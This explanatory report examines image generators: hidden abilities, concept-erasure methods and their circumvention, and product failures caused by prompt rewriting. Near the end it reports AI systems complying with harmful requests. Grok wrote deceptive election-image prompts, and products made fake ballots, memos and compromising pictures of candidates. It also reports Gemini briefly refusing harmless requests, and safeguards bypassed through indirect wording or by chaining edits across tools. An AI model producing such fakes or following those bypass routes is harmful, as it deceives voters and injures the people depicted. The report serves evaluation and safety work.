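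With ordinary requests, some of the five runs produced small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. With either of the other methods, every run could produce them after about 6,000 steps. Neither the loss nor the accuracy on ordinary requests showed that anything had changed at that point.

Edits to activations sometimes supply an ability rather than reveal one, but the exaggerated request involved no editing and began to work at about the same time as the intervention. Neither worked before then. Park and colleagues also put the component that processes requests from a fully trained model into earlier copies. Ordinary requests then succeeded from about the same point, which suggests that the later training mainly taught the model to connect the request with something it could already draw.

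The same gap appeared with photographs. The team trained a model on celebrity pictures but left out women with hats. Ordinary requests for them still failed after two million training steps, whereas interventions began to succeed after roughly half a million. This is the best evidence that the effect extends beyond coloured circles, but it covers only one pair of attributes in a small model, and Park and colleagues call for more work on real data.

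Captions that leave out the obvious may contribute to the problem. People seldom write "red strawberry", so a model may treat redness as part of what "strawberry" means. Park and colleagues show an advanced image generator producing a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. To imitate this, they removed the word "red" from some of the captions for red triangles. As they increased the share of captions without the word, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones. When half of the captions lacked the word, three of five runs still failed on ordinary requests after 2,000 training steps, while exaggerated requests worked after about 1,000.

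A model's failure on a few plainly worded prompts is weak evidence to a developer that the model lacks an ability. Using an exaggerated prompt requires no access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user could find by chance an ability that the testers missed.

### What the training data do not rule out

A list of what is in the training pictures does not cover everything a model can depict. If a model can draw 1,000 people, 1,000 places and 1,000 actions, and can combine them freely, it can depict a billion different scenes. It can make a fake of a senator robbing a bank without having been trained on a photograph of that event, or of any senator committing a crime.

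The list does not guarantee an ability either, as the red strawberry shows. It is better evidence about parts than about combinations, and even a part may take only a few examples to learn. In Okawa and colleagues' experiments with shapes, about ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colour, while changing shape took more. These numbers come from a training set of 5,000 pictures and cannot be scaled up to a web-sized one. Still, they give some reason to doubt that removing most pictures of a subject will remove the ability to draw it.

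Theory gives one reason to expect generators to often combine familiar elements in new ways. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) analyses invented grammars like the one in the earlier experiments with strings of symbols. The number of examples needed to learn the rules grows as a power of the data's dimension (the number of values in each example), not exponentially. A model that learns the rules can therefore produce far more valid combinations than it has seen. But developers have no such grammar for photographs, so they cannot use the theory to list what a generator will combine.

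### A video model that solves mazes

The broadest claim about unplanned abilities concerns Google's video generator Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave the model a starting picture and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it produced carried out the task. "Zero-shot" means the model receives an instruction but no training for that task. The researchers generated 18,384 videos covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured more systematically.

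Veo 3 could outline objects, sharpen blurred pictures, change a person's pose and turn a selfie into a professional-looking portrait. It also solved mazes by moving a red circle along the path to a green one. Given ten attempts per maze, it found a valid route through 78% of the 5 × 5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about three months earlier. When prompted to line up all the animals in a picture, it included the right number in up to 93% of cases, again with ten attempts.

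Allowing ten attempts greatly raises the success rate. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 78% success rate over ten attempts would mean about 14% on any single one. For tasks judged by eye, Wiedemer and colleagues counted any success in 12 videos as a sign of ability, and a rate close to 100% as a sign of reliability. That distinction is reasonable, and ability may matter more for misuse, since someone making a fake can discard the failures. But a model that "can solve" a task in this sense may still fail on most attempts.

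Another problem is that the service uses a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach the video generator. The researchers acknowledge that this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they found that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably find the answer from the picture alone, so the rewriter is unlikely to explain those results.

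It is also hard to verify that the tasks were new to the model. Google has not published Veo's training videos, so outsiders cannot check whether they included animated maze solutions. Veo 3 separated objects from their background better when the researchers asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66 on a measure of overlap), possibly because many of its training videos used green screens.

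Veo 3's abilities were also uneven. It could complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but did worse than chance on rotation and reflection. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), by other researchers, reached a more cautious verdict. Experts wrote the prompts and generated six videos for each. The study found some potential for visual reasoning, but Veo 3 often failed when the target was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

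Wiedemer and colleagues regard their scores as a lower bound on what the model can do, because a different wording or starting picture might work better. On one symmetry task, the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points. This gap supports their claim, but it also makes it harder to certify that a model cannot do something. Because they tested a version of Veo 3 that was already public, the study does not establish what Google had found in its own tests before the release.

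### Measuring before release

A test before release measures a model that already exists. OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 with deliberately difficult prompts, for example, is useful for deciding whether to release that product with those checks. It does not predict which new scenes the next model will be able to draw, or how the same model will respond to a kind of prompt that the testers did not try.

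To forecast an ability, developers would have to name it before training and state how large a model or how long a training run it should require. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast loss and average quality. For a particular ability, they could test its parts separately on small models and on saved copies of the large one, using exaggerated prompts and interventions as well as plain requests. In the experiments with circles, such tests would have revealed the hidden ability about 2,000 steps before ordinary prompts did, but only if the testers had thought to ask for small blue circles.

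## Can researchers steer a model or remove an ability from it?

People can control an image generator quite well without understanding what happens inside it. They rewrite a prompt, change a setting or train a small add-on, then look at the result and try again. This often gets them the picture they want. Preventing unwanted pictures is harder, because a method that works on every prompt a team tests may still fail on others.

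### Guidance

Changing the prompt is the simplest form of control, but it is a blunt one. As Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept Sliders*, a new wording often rearranges the whole picture. Guidance instead strengthens the prompt's influence without changing its words, by exaggerating the difference between the model's noise estimates with and without the prompt. If g stands for w + 1, the formula given earlier becomes

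guided estimate = e(empty) + g × [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

Suppose the two estimates of a value are 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.3 with the real one. If the guidance strength g is 1, the result is 0.3, as if there were no guidance. If g is 7.5, a strength that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) used in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, the result is 0.95, far above both estimates.

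By Bayes' rule, exaggerating the difference roughly means favouring each picture in proportion to

P(picture) × P(prompt, given the picture)ᵍ

Suppose two pictures are equally common, but one has a 90% chance of deserving the label "dog" and the other 60%. With a guidance strength, g, of 1, the first is 1.5 times as likely to appear as the second. With a g of 7.5, it is about 21 times as likely. Strong guidance should therefore produce dogs that are more obvious but less varied. Users can find a good strength by trying several, without knowing how the model represents dogs.

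Guidance can also steer a picture away from an unwanted subject, which the user names in a negative prompt. A method called Safe Latent Diffusion does the same for a set of unsafe subjects.

Other tools accept pictures as well as words. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) mention several in *SliderSpace*, including ControlNet, which lets users specify a layout, and methods that use a photograph of a person to make new pictures of the same person.

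### Adapters and sliders

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains while the original model stays frozen. The most common kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a layer's table of weights W₀ as follows:

W = W₀ + α × B × A

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Their product is the same size as W₀, but together they contain far fewer numbers. A layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs has about 1.6 million weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows, the adapter for that layer has 10,240 numbers, or about 0.6% as many.

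To train an adapter on a person or a style, the software runs ordinary diffusion training on example pictures but adjusts only A and B. Nobody has to know what any of the weights do. After training, α sets the adapter's strength.

In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota and colleagues used adapters to make adjustable controls for attributes such as age and weather. An age slider needs no photographs, because the frozen model supplies the training target:

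target for "person" = e("person") + η × [e("old person") − e("young person")]

η sets the size of the shift. Training adjusts the adapter until the model gives roughly this estimate for the prompt "person" alone. A positive α then makes people older and a negative one makes them younger. One pair of prompts may also capture an unwanted attribute, so the team added the same race names to both prompts to keep age edits from changing race.

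For attributes that are hard to describe in words, the team trained the adapter on pairs of pictures, using a negative α for the "before" pictures and a positive α for the "after" ones. One slider trained this way could make the average eye area 2.75 times as large.

The team compared text-based sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, an earlier editing method that changes attention maps. The age slider moved pictures further towards the intended description (3.93 against 1.10 on a text-matching score) and changed everything else less (0.06 against 0.15 on a measure of visual difference). The rust slider was about as effective as Prompt-to-Prompt, but again caused less unintended change.

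Another slider reduced the number of distorted hands in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, and people in a user study found the results more realistic. The team did this without explaining why the model draws hands badly.

Newer sliders are easier to train or use. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes an adapter, trained on very little data, that switches the lights in a scene on or off depending on the sign of α. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes sliders that need no training and work on images, audio and video.

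### Finding attributes without naming them

These sliders all require someone to choose an attribute first. Gandikota and colleagues designed SliderSpace to find attributes automatically. It generates about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster", using different seeds. It encodes each picture with CLIP, a separate network that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. A standard statistical method then finds the directions in which these encodings vary most, each at right angles to the others.

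The software trains one adapter for each direction by minimising

1 − cos(change in the picture's encoding, chosen direction)

This quantity is 0 when the adapter moves the encoding exactly along the chosen direction and 1 when it moves it at right angles. The method can find 64 directions in under two hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The researchers then had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, name the directions from pairs of pictures showing each adapter's effect.

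To test the sliders, the team made pictures with three randomly chosen sliders switched on. People judged grids of these pictures to be more diverse than grids from the original model 72% of the time, and more useful 66% of the time.

SliderSpace lets developers explore what a model can draw from a prompt, but it does not explain how the model draws it. The directions it finds depend on which differences CLIP can detect. Because the method looks for the largest variations, it could easily miss rare ones, including harmful ones.

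### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to remove an ability from a model by filtering its training images. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered out explicit images, then trained the model for 150,000 hours of GPU time. Gandikota and colleagues tested the result with 4,703 prompts from a collection designed to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, or 48% fewer.

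Filters miss some pictures, and the experiments with coloured shapes suggest that a model may need only a few to learn from. Users also reported that version 2.0 made worse pictures in general, possibly because the filtering had also removed pictures of other subjects. This is hard to check because a proper comparison would require training a second model that differed only in the filtering, which is expensive.

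The developers of GLIDE, an earlier generator, removed all images of people from its training data. That would prevent deepfakes more reliably, but few users would want a general-purpose generator that could not draw people.

### Training a model away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, changes a finished model instead, and needs only the name of the unwanted concept. Gandikota and colleagues make a copy of the model and train it while the original stays frozen. The copy partly denoises a picture using a prompt such as "Van Gogh". The original then makes two noise estimates for that picture, one with the prompt and one without, and the software combines them into a target:

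target for "Van Gogh" = e(empty) − η × [e("Van Gogh") − e(empty)]

This is guidance with the sign reversed. If the estimates are 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.3 for "Van Gogh", and η is 1, the target is 0.1. Training adjusts the copy until its estimate for "Van Gogh" is close to the target, so the prompt leads away from the style. The process takes 1,000 training steps and requires no collected pictures.

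The choice of which layers to train affects what the model stops producing. For ESD-x, the team trained only the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. This mainly removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him. For ESD-u, they trained the remaining layers, and this also removed parts of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for removing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt does not mention it.

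On the same 4,703 prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of pictures with detected nudity by 83%, from 796 to 134. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction to 92% but also did more damage to other pictures. A classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7% at the lower setting and 34% at the higher one.

The team also removed ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78% to 13%, while recognition of the other nine fell from 78% to 63%. Results varied widely between objects. Recognition of French horns dropped from 99.6% to 0.4%, but the other objects were also recognised much less often. Churches were still recognisable 54% of the time, because the model often dropped the crosses but kept the buildings.

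### Damage to similar concepts

The side effects of erasing a concept are often greatest for similar concepts. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tested five erasure methods on more than 100 concepts in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. After they erased koalas, for example, the models struggled to draw tree kangaroos.

A method called Receler cut recognition of erased objects from 86.5% to 8.1%, but recognition of similar objects also fell, from 85.0% to 65.4%. When it erased artists' styles, recognition of similar artists' styles fell even more, from 69.0% to 22.8%. UCE, which calculates new attention weights directly instead of training them, preserved similar objects much better (82.7%), but the erased object was still recognisable 41.8% of the time. Amara and colleagues concluded that many of these methods were not ready for real-world use.

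Erasing a concept can also damage concepts that don't resemble it. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a model got worse at drawing an oboe and a bell cote (a small housing for church bells) whichever concept the researchers erased. Before any erasure, the model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others, so poorly learned concepts may be especially easy to damage.

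The trade-off between removal and quality affects autoregressive image generators, which make a picture piece by piece, as well as diffusion models. *Obliviate* (2026) presents a similar method for autoregressive generators. Stronger erasure generally reduced quality, but the amount varied by model. Moderate settings worked well for Liquid, while stronger erasure made EMU3-Gen's pictures much worse. A developer would therefore have to find the right strength for each model.

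### Suppressing features

*SAeUron* uses the features found by a sparse autoencoder to remove concepts during generation. To find the features for a concept such as "butterfly", the researchers gave each feature a score at every denoising step:

score = (feature's share of all activity in butterfly pictures) − (its share in other pictures)

A feature that supplies 5% of the activity in butterfly pictures and 0.1% in other pictures scores 0.049. Most features scored close to zero, and the researchers selected the few with very high scores. When one of these is more active than average, the software multiplies its activation by a negative number and passes the result to the next part of the model, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

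The researchers tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a standard collection of 50 styles and 20 objects. Classifiers checked whether the target had disappeared and whether everything else was still recognisable. The table compares SAeUron with ESD and with SalUn, which retrains the weights most relevant to the concept.

| | SAeUron | ESD | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removing a style** | | | |
| Target style gone | 96.8% | 98.6% | 86.3% |
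| Other styles kept | 98.7% | 81.0% | 90.4% |
| Objects kept | 98.1% | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| **Removing an object** | | | |
| Target object gone | 84.2% | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| Other objects kept | 90.1% | 55.8% | 96.4% |
| Styles kept | 76.8% | 44.2% | 99.6% |

For styles, SAeUron had the best overall balance of the ten methods in the study. This is good evidence that knowing something about a model's internal features can make control more precise. But such knowledge isn't essential, because SalUn uses no named features and does better than SAeUron on all three measures for objects.

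SAeUron had an advantage in the test because its autoencoders had been trained on the same styles and objects, though with different prompts. SAeUron was less accurate with concepts that the autoencoder had not seen, and it made generation about 10% slower.

Two successors try to match the features more closely to concepts. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the autoencoder with concept labels, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training term that separates the patterns of activity for different concepts.

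In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) go further and assign each concept its own block of numbers in advance. Training the system on about 1,500 encoded prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 took 12 minutes. They could then remove a concept by setting its block to zero, or swap it for another. They checked just over 50 pictures in which they had changed the hair colour, and the edit had worked in all of them. With so few pictures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case, and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture.

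### Avoiding a concept or losing it

A model that no longer draws a church when asked may have lost the ability, or it may only have stopped connecting the word "church" with images it can still draw. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first destruction and the second avoidance. Asking the model for a church can't show which has happened, because it fails to draw one in both cases.

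Researchers have often recovered concepts that a model had supposedly lost. Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles, and tested the resulting models for leftover knowledge in several ways. The table shows how often classifiers recognised the erased concept after an ordinary prompt and in the test that generally revealed the most, along with the accuracy for unrelated concepts.

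| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, stress test | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts, but their results differ in the stress test. The three that did best in it also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. One of the three, gradient ascent, trains the model to be less likely to produce pictures of the concept, whatever the prompt. Some methods that did well in this test did worse in others, so Lu and colleagues recommend using several tests.

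Lu and colleagues also examined what the models drew instead of the erased concept. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to draw one consistent substitute. The researchers would expect this if the concept had been destroyed, because the prompt would still lead to the same region of possible pictures and the model would draw the nearest thing it could. The two versions of ESD produced more varied substitutes, closer to what the model draws without a prompt. The researchers caution that the distinction is not absolute and that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

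Passing every existing test would not prove that a model has lost a concept, because a new test might find it, as happened with the hidden abilities of newly trained models.

Developers also can't always be sure what to remove. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase the related style of Edvard Munch. The question is harder for deepfakes, because the harm may lie in a combination of acceptable parts. For example, a developer may want a model to draw a politician, a police officer and a pair of handcuffs, but not the politician being arrested. Most of the tests described here involved removing objects, styles or nudity, so they provide little evidence of how well the methods would remove one person's likeness while preserving similar faces.

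### Why open weights limit control

A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine erasure with checks on prompts and pictures, and can replace a method that fails. It loses this control over any copy that others download. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily disable it because the code and weights were public. Users with their own copy could also turn off feature suppression, which works only while the autoencoder is running.

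Erasing a concept from the weights avoids that problem, and in 2023 Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent their method even with access to the weights. The later stress tests contradict this. Anyone who has the weights can also train them further. A few photographs are enough to teach an open model to draw a person whom the developers removed or who was never in the training data. Ordinary users customise models in the same way, so developers cannot easily prevent this without restricting ordinary customisation too.

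The argument for erasing concepts anyway is that it makes misuse harder. Disabling a separate filter takes little effort, but retraining a model takes pictures, suitable hardware and some skill. Many people will also use a model without modifying it, and for them the drop from 796 explicit pictures to 134 still holds. Developers can also try to make retraining harder. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes IMMA, a method that alters a model's weights before release so that they resist unauthorised fine-tuning.

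Researchers have less evidence about how much time or money a determined person would need to get around these measures. The drop to 134 came from tests with fixed prompts, not with users trying to defeat the erasure, and Lu and colleagues measured how often concepts returned rather than the time or money needed to restore them. Training an adapter can be quick. SliderSpace trained 64 of them in under two hours, although these only controlled variations that the model could already produce. One person can also retrain a model and share it with many others who lack the skill to do so. Erasure therefore probably does more to reduce casual misuse of an open model than to stop someone determined to restore what the developers removed.

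## Why do finished image products behave in ways their makers did not intend?

Erasing a concept or editing a feature changes the generator, but a finished product has other parts that can change the picture, such as the prompt rewriter and the safety checks. An unexpected picture can come from any of these parts, the rules they apply, or the generator itself. The generator probably wasn't the main cause of several recent failures, and better testing could have caught them without any new knowledge of neural networks.

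### Farms without barns

The clearest case involves pictures of farms. Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, tested DALL·E 3, which was then the image generator in ChatGPT. They wrote 48 prompts for dairy and pig farms and generated 100 pictures from each, or 4,800 in all. Some prompts were just "A dairy farm" or "A pig farm", while others specified a typical farm or an accurate picture of what most such farms look like. Some also named a country. The researchers ran every prompt with and without an extra line meant to stop the automatic rewriting of prompts.

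Most farm animals in industrialised countries live indoors, yet plain requests produced cows on pasture in 100% of the dairy pictures and pigs outdoors in 99% of the pig pictures. When the requests asked for reality, 94% of the dairy pictures and 91% of the pig pictures still showed outdoor farms.

GPT-4, the language model that rewrote the prompts, had added the meadows. One rewritten request for a dairy farm began with "a vast field of lush, green grass under a clear blue sky". In *Guest speaker Sky Sheng*, visst's write-up of a talk by the study's lead author, the rewritten version of a request for reality describes a wide field of grazing Holstein cows and a large red barn with white trim. DALL·E 3 was therefore following the rewritten prompts when it drew a pasture.

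The extra line ended "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* traces it to OpenAI's guide for developers. The line kept nearly all the plain requests from being rewritten, and 60% of the dairy pictures then showed cows indoors, while 96% of the pig pictures showed pigs indoors behind metal railings. For requests for "typical" farms, the figures were 56% and 82%. These results are strong evidence against the idea that DALL·E 3 was trained on too few pictures of indoor farms to draw one. The generator may still have had some bias of its own, since many of the dairy pictures did not show cows indoors even without rewriting.

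The evidence that rewriting explains the 94% figure is weaker, because the extra line did not stop requests for reality from being rewritten. It only made the rewritten prompts simpler, and the share of outdoor scenes fell to 77% for dairy farms and 81% for pig farms, so the researchers could not see what DALL·E 3 would have drawn from the original requests. Rewriting is still the most likely explanation, given its effect on the other prompts.

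With rewriting, 90% to 100% of the dairy pictures showed pasture for every country named in the prompts. The table gives the results for plain requests without rewriting.

| Country | Dairy pictures showing pasture, no rewriting | Actual access to pasture |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | under 3% |
| Germany | 6% | 50% in 2012, projected to fall to 5% by 2025 |
| New Zealand | 29% | 99% |

The generator had evidently learned something about regional differences, which the rewriting hid. But without rewriting, its pictures of New Zealand farms were far from accurate, and the meadows that the rewriting added happened to bring them closer to the truth. Removing the rewriting would therefore have fixed the pictures of one country's farms but made the New Zealand pictures worse.

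OpenAI introduced prompt rewriting to add detail, reduce bias in pictures of people, and keep out public figures and brands. It has published one set of instructions for the rewriting model, but not the full rules. The rewriting model is itself a neural network, and the study does not explain why it associated farms with meadows. But OpenAI did not need to know the cause to notice the problem, because the rewritten prompts were in plain English and someone who read ten of them for "A dairy farm" would have seen the pattern.

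OpenAI's tests were unlikely to reveal whether DALL·E 3 tended to put farm animals in fields. Sheng and colleagues examined a public set of 8,000 prompts that OpenAI had used to measure how well DALL·E 3 followed instructions. Cattle appeared in 93 prompts; 58 of these described pastoral scenes and only 6 described cows indoors. Pigs appeared in one prompt, which was about cooking. A product that put nearly all farm animals in fields could therefore have scored well on this test.

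Disclosure would also have helped, because someone who saw the rewritten prompt could at least have worked out where the meadow came from. OpenAI described the rewriting in its documentation for developers but, according to the study, did not tell people who used ChatGPT's website or app.

OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator in April 2025. Its newer products also rewrite prompts, but the study can't show whether those products still put farm animals outdoors.

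### A correction applied too widely

Google had a similar problem with Gemini in February 2024, when it suspended the chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people. Gemini appeared to produce racially diverse images when asked for a German soldier in the Second World War, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that month that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and had refused some harmless requests.

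Both companies were trying to correct a known weakness of image generators, which tend to draw too narrow a range of people. Their changes had bad effects on requests that the developers had apparently not considered. The evidence about the cause is better for the farms, because Sheng and colleagues could suppress the rewriting and compare the results, whereas the explanation for Gemini comes from Google. Raghavan's account is clearer about the mistaken decision than about the mechanism, because "tuning" can mean training the network further or changing the instructions around it.

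A better understanding of the network might have helped Google correct the fault more precisely. But Google could have found the fault by testing requests for soldiers, monarchs and other historical figures. Outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped such tests or ran them and released the product anyway. Maria Curi, a technology policy reporter at Axios, told CBS News at the time that nobody outside the companies knew exactly what their testing involved.

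### Fake election pictures

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested image products before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the method to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team started from false claims that recur in American elections, such as widespread mail-ballot fraud. They asked chatbots how to make convincing evidence for these claims, then asked for 100 prompts that anyone could paste into an image tool. Most of the chatbots refused to write the prompts, but xAI's Grok complied.

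The researchers then tried the prompts, and every tool made at least some deceptive material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a picture of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a picture of a made-up raid on a voter registration drive.

In October the Brennan Center reran its spring tests on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company's safeguards had really improved, evidently OpenAI's. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round, but in October it consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. Two other products had become more useful for deception. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced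 a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

OpenAI's improvement came from changing what ChatGPT was supposed to do, which doesn't require understanding how the generator draws a ballot. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) quotes a rule that OpenAI announced in May, under which ChatGPT turns requests for pictures of election interference into illustrations. The outlet's reporter asked for a photorealistic picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and got a cartoon, then asked again for realism and got a better-looking cartoon.

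OpenAI's rule left a large gap. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked ChatGPT Images 2.5 for 20 compromising pictures of named candidates, ten from each main party. It made 16, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026). One showed a Senate candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although there is no evidence that they ever met. Infobae suggests that NewsGuard's result may differ so much from the Brennan Center's because NewsGuard focused on real people. The wording of OpenAI's rule supports this, because it covers election interference and pictures that might discourage voting, and a picture of a candidate at a party is not obviously either. OpenAI told NewsGuard that it prohibits using its tools to interfere in elections and takes action against users who try.

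The 80% rate is also far above the 1.09% that OpenAI reported when it tested one of the Images 2.5 models with deliberately difficult prompts. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different prompts and possibly from different judgements about what counts as a violation. NewsGuard also made only 20 requests, so even if they were typical of their kind, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. But the average failure rate over many kinds of forbidden picture can be low even when the rate for one kind is very high, and OpenAI would have needed a separate figure for named candidates to see this.

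By 2026 the companies had also had plenty of warning about this kind of failure, even if none of them intended it. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested four image tools, including ChatGPT Plus and Midjourney, with 40 prompts. Its *Fake Image Factories* reports that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases.

### Why outside tests seldom identify a cause

Meta AI may have produced the fake executive order because Meta relaxed its policy, replaced the generator or weakened a check. The different answers in April and October could also be due to chance, since the same product can respond differently to the same request. Repeating the request many times on each date would help rule out chance, but distinguishing the other explanations would require Meta's records of what each part of the product did.

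Comparing two versions of a product can narrow down the possible causes of its behavior. In the first round of Brennan Center tests, a slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security. It offered to make one marked as fictional, but refused to remove the mark. The faster version removed it on request. ChatGPT could evidently produce the memo without the mark, so the refusal depended on which version handled the request. OpenAI has since fixed this. In October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused. Testing every version with the same requests would have revealed the inconsistency before release.

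A chatbot's own explanation of its behaviour is less reliable. Grok told the researchers that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities, and Norden thought this matched the instructions xAI had published. In later runs Grok no longer gave this explanation but still wrote all the prompts. The missing rule may have been only part of the cause, or the explanation may have had little to do with Grok's behaviour.

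Some failures involve more than one company. When the researchers asked Runway, another image tool, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. They uploaded the result to Google's Gemini and asked it to replace the letters with ballots, and it did. Runway's safeguard worked in its own product but could not stop another tool from editing the picture. Google could have looked for this weakness by testing edits to uploaded pictures as well as requests for new ones.

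A newer version isn't necessarily safer. In autumn 2026, EURweb reported on a study in which some recent OpenAI and Google image models did worse than their predecessors in tests of nudity safeguards. According to EURweb, the study did not establish why. A company can catch such a decline by running the same tests on every version. To fix it reliably, its engineers may also need to know whether the fault lies in the generator or in the checks around it.

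### Edits that change a person

Image editors can also change features that matter more to the person pictured than to the developer. Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women's images, Guardian finds* reports that in October 2026 The Guardian tested several chatbots on pictures of women. ChatGPT and Grok removed a hijab from an AI-generated picture when asked, but both refused to remove a dress. Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, saying it could not do so without the woman's consent. When the newspaper asked it to make her look more "Western", it produced a picture of her without it.

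Here the products did what the user asked, so the problem is mainly what the companies allowed. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate described the different treatment of hijabs and dresses as a gap in the guidelines. Gemini's first answer, however, suggests that it did have a suitable rule, but the rule applied to a direct request and not to an indirect one with the same result. Testers could have found this by comparing the finished picture with the original, regardless of how the user had worded the request.

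In other cases, nobody wants the change. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that AI editing had smoothed away the signs of it in a workplace photograph. BBC Wales then tested several AI tools and found that they removed visible differences from pictures of people.

The generator could be more to blame here than it was for the farms. Some editing programs add noise to a photograph and then denoise it, which can blur a small mark until the model has to guess what was there. Suppose 1% of the training faces had a scar in a certain place, and the noisy picture is ten times as likely if there is a scar as if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a scar are

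(1 ÷ 99) × 10 ≈ 0.10

or a probability of about 9%. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would draw smooth skin 91% of the time, even though the photograph itself favoured the scar. The numbers are invented, and neither Morgan's photograph nor the BBC's tests establish that this is what happened.

The instructions could equally be at fault. A request to make someone look "professional" or "normal" does not define those words, and a language model that rewrites the request in more detail might add a phrase such as "clear skin". The method from the farm study could help distinguish these explanations. If the marks stayed when the rewriting was off, the rewriting would be the likely cause. If they still vanished, the developers would have reason to examine the generator and its training pictures.

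Understanding the network could therefore help more here than in the other cases, both in predicting which features an edit is likely to remove and in correcting the model. But developers could have discovered the problem by editing photographs of people with scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, and asking those people to check the results. They could also limit the damage without retraining the model. For example, when a user asks for a new background, the software can copy the face from the original photograph.

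## Does the lack of understanding make misuse harder to anticipate?

Outsiders found the failures with farms and election pictures by typing ordinary requests. Misuse can be harder to test for, because testers have to guess what other people will want from a product and how hard they will try to get it. One argument holds that ignorance about generators makes this worse:

1. Nobody can list everything that a large image generator can make.
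2. Therefore nobody can list the harmful things it can make.
3. Therefore developers will leave some harms unguarded until somebody has suffered them.

Generators can combine people, places and actions that never appeared together in a training image, and they may have abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

The second step holds only for a list of individual pictures. Nobody could describe every possible fake photograph of a senator taking a bribe, but a list of categories can cover them all with one entry, "politicians committing crimes". Safeguards also work on categories, so a filter can recognise nudity without a catalogue of every nude picture a model might produce.

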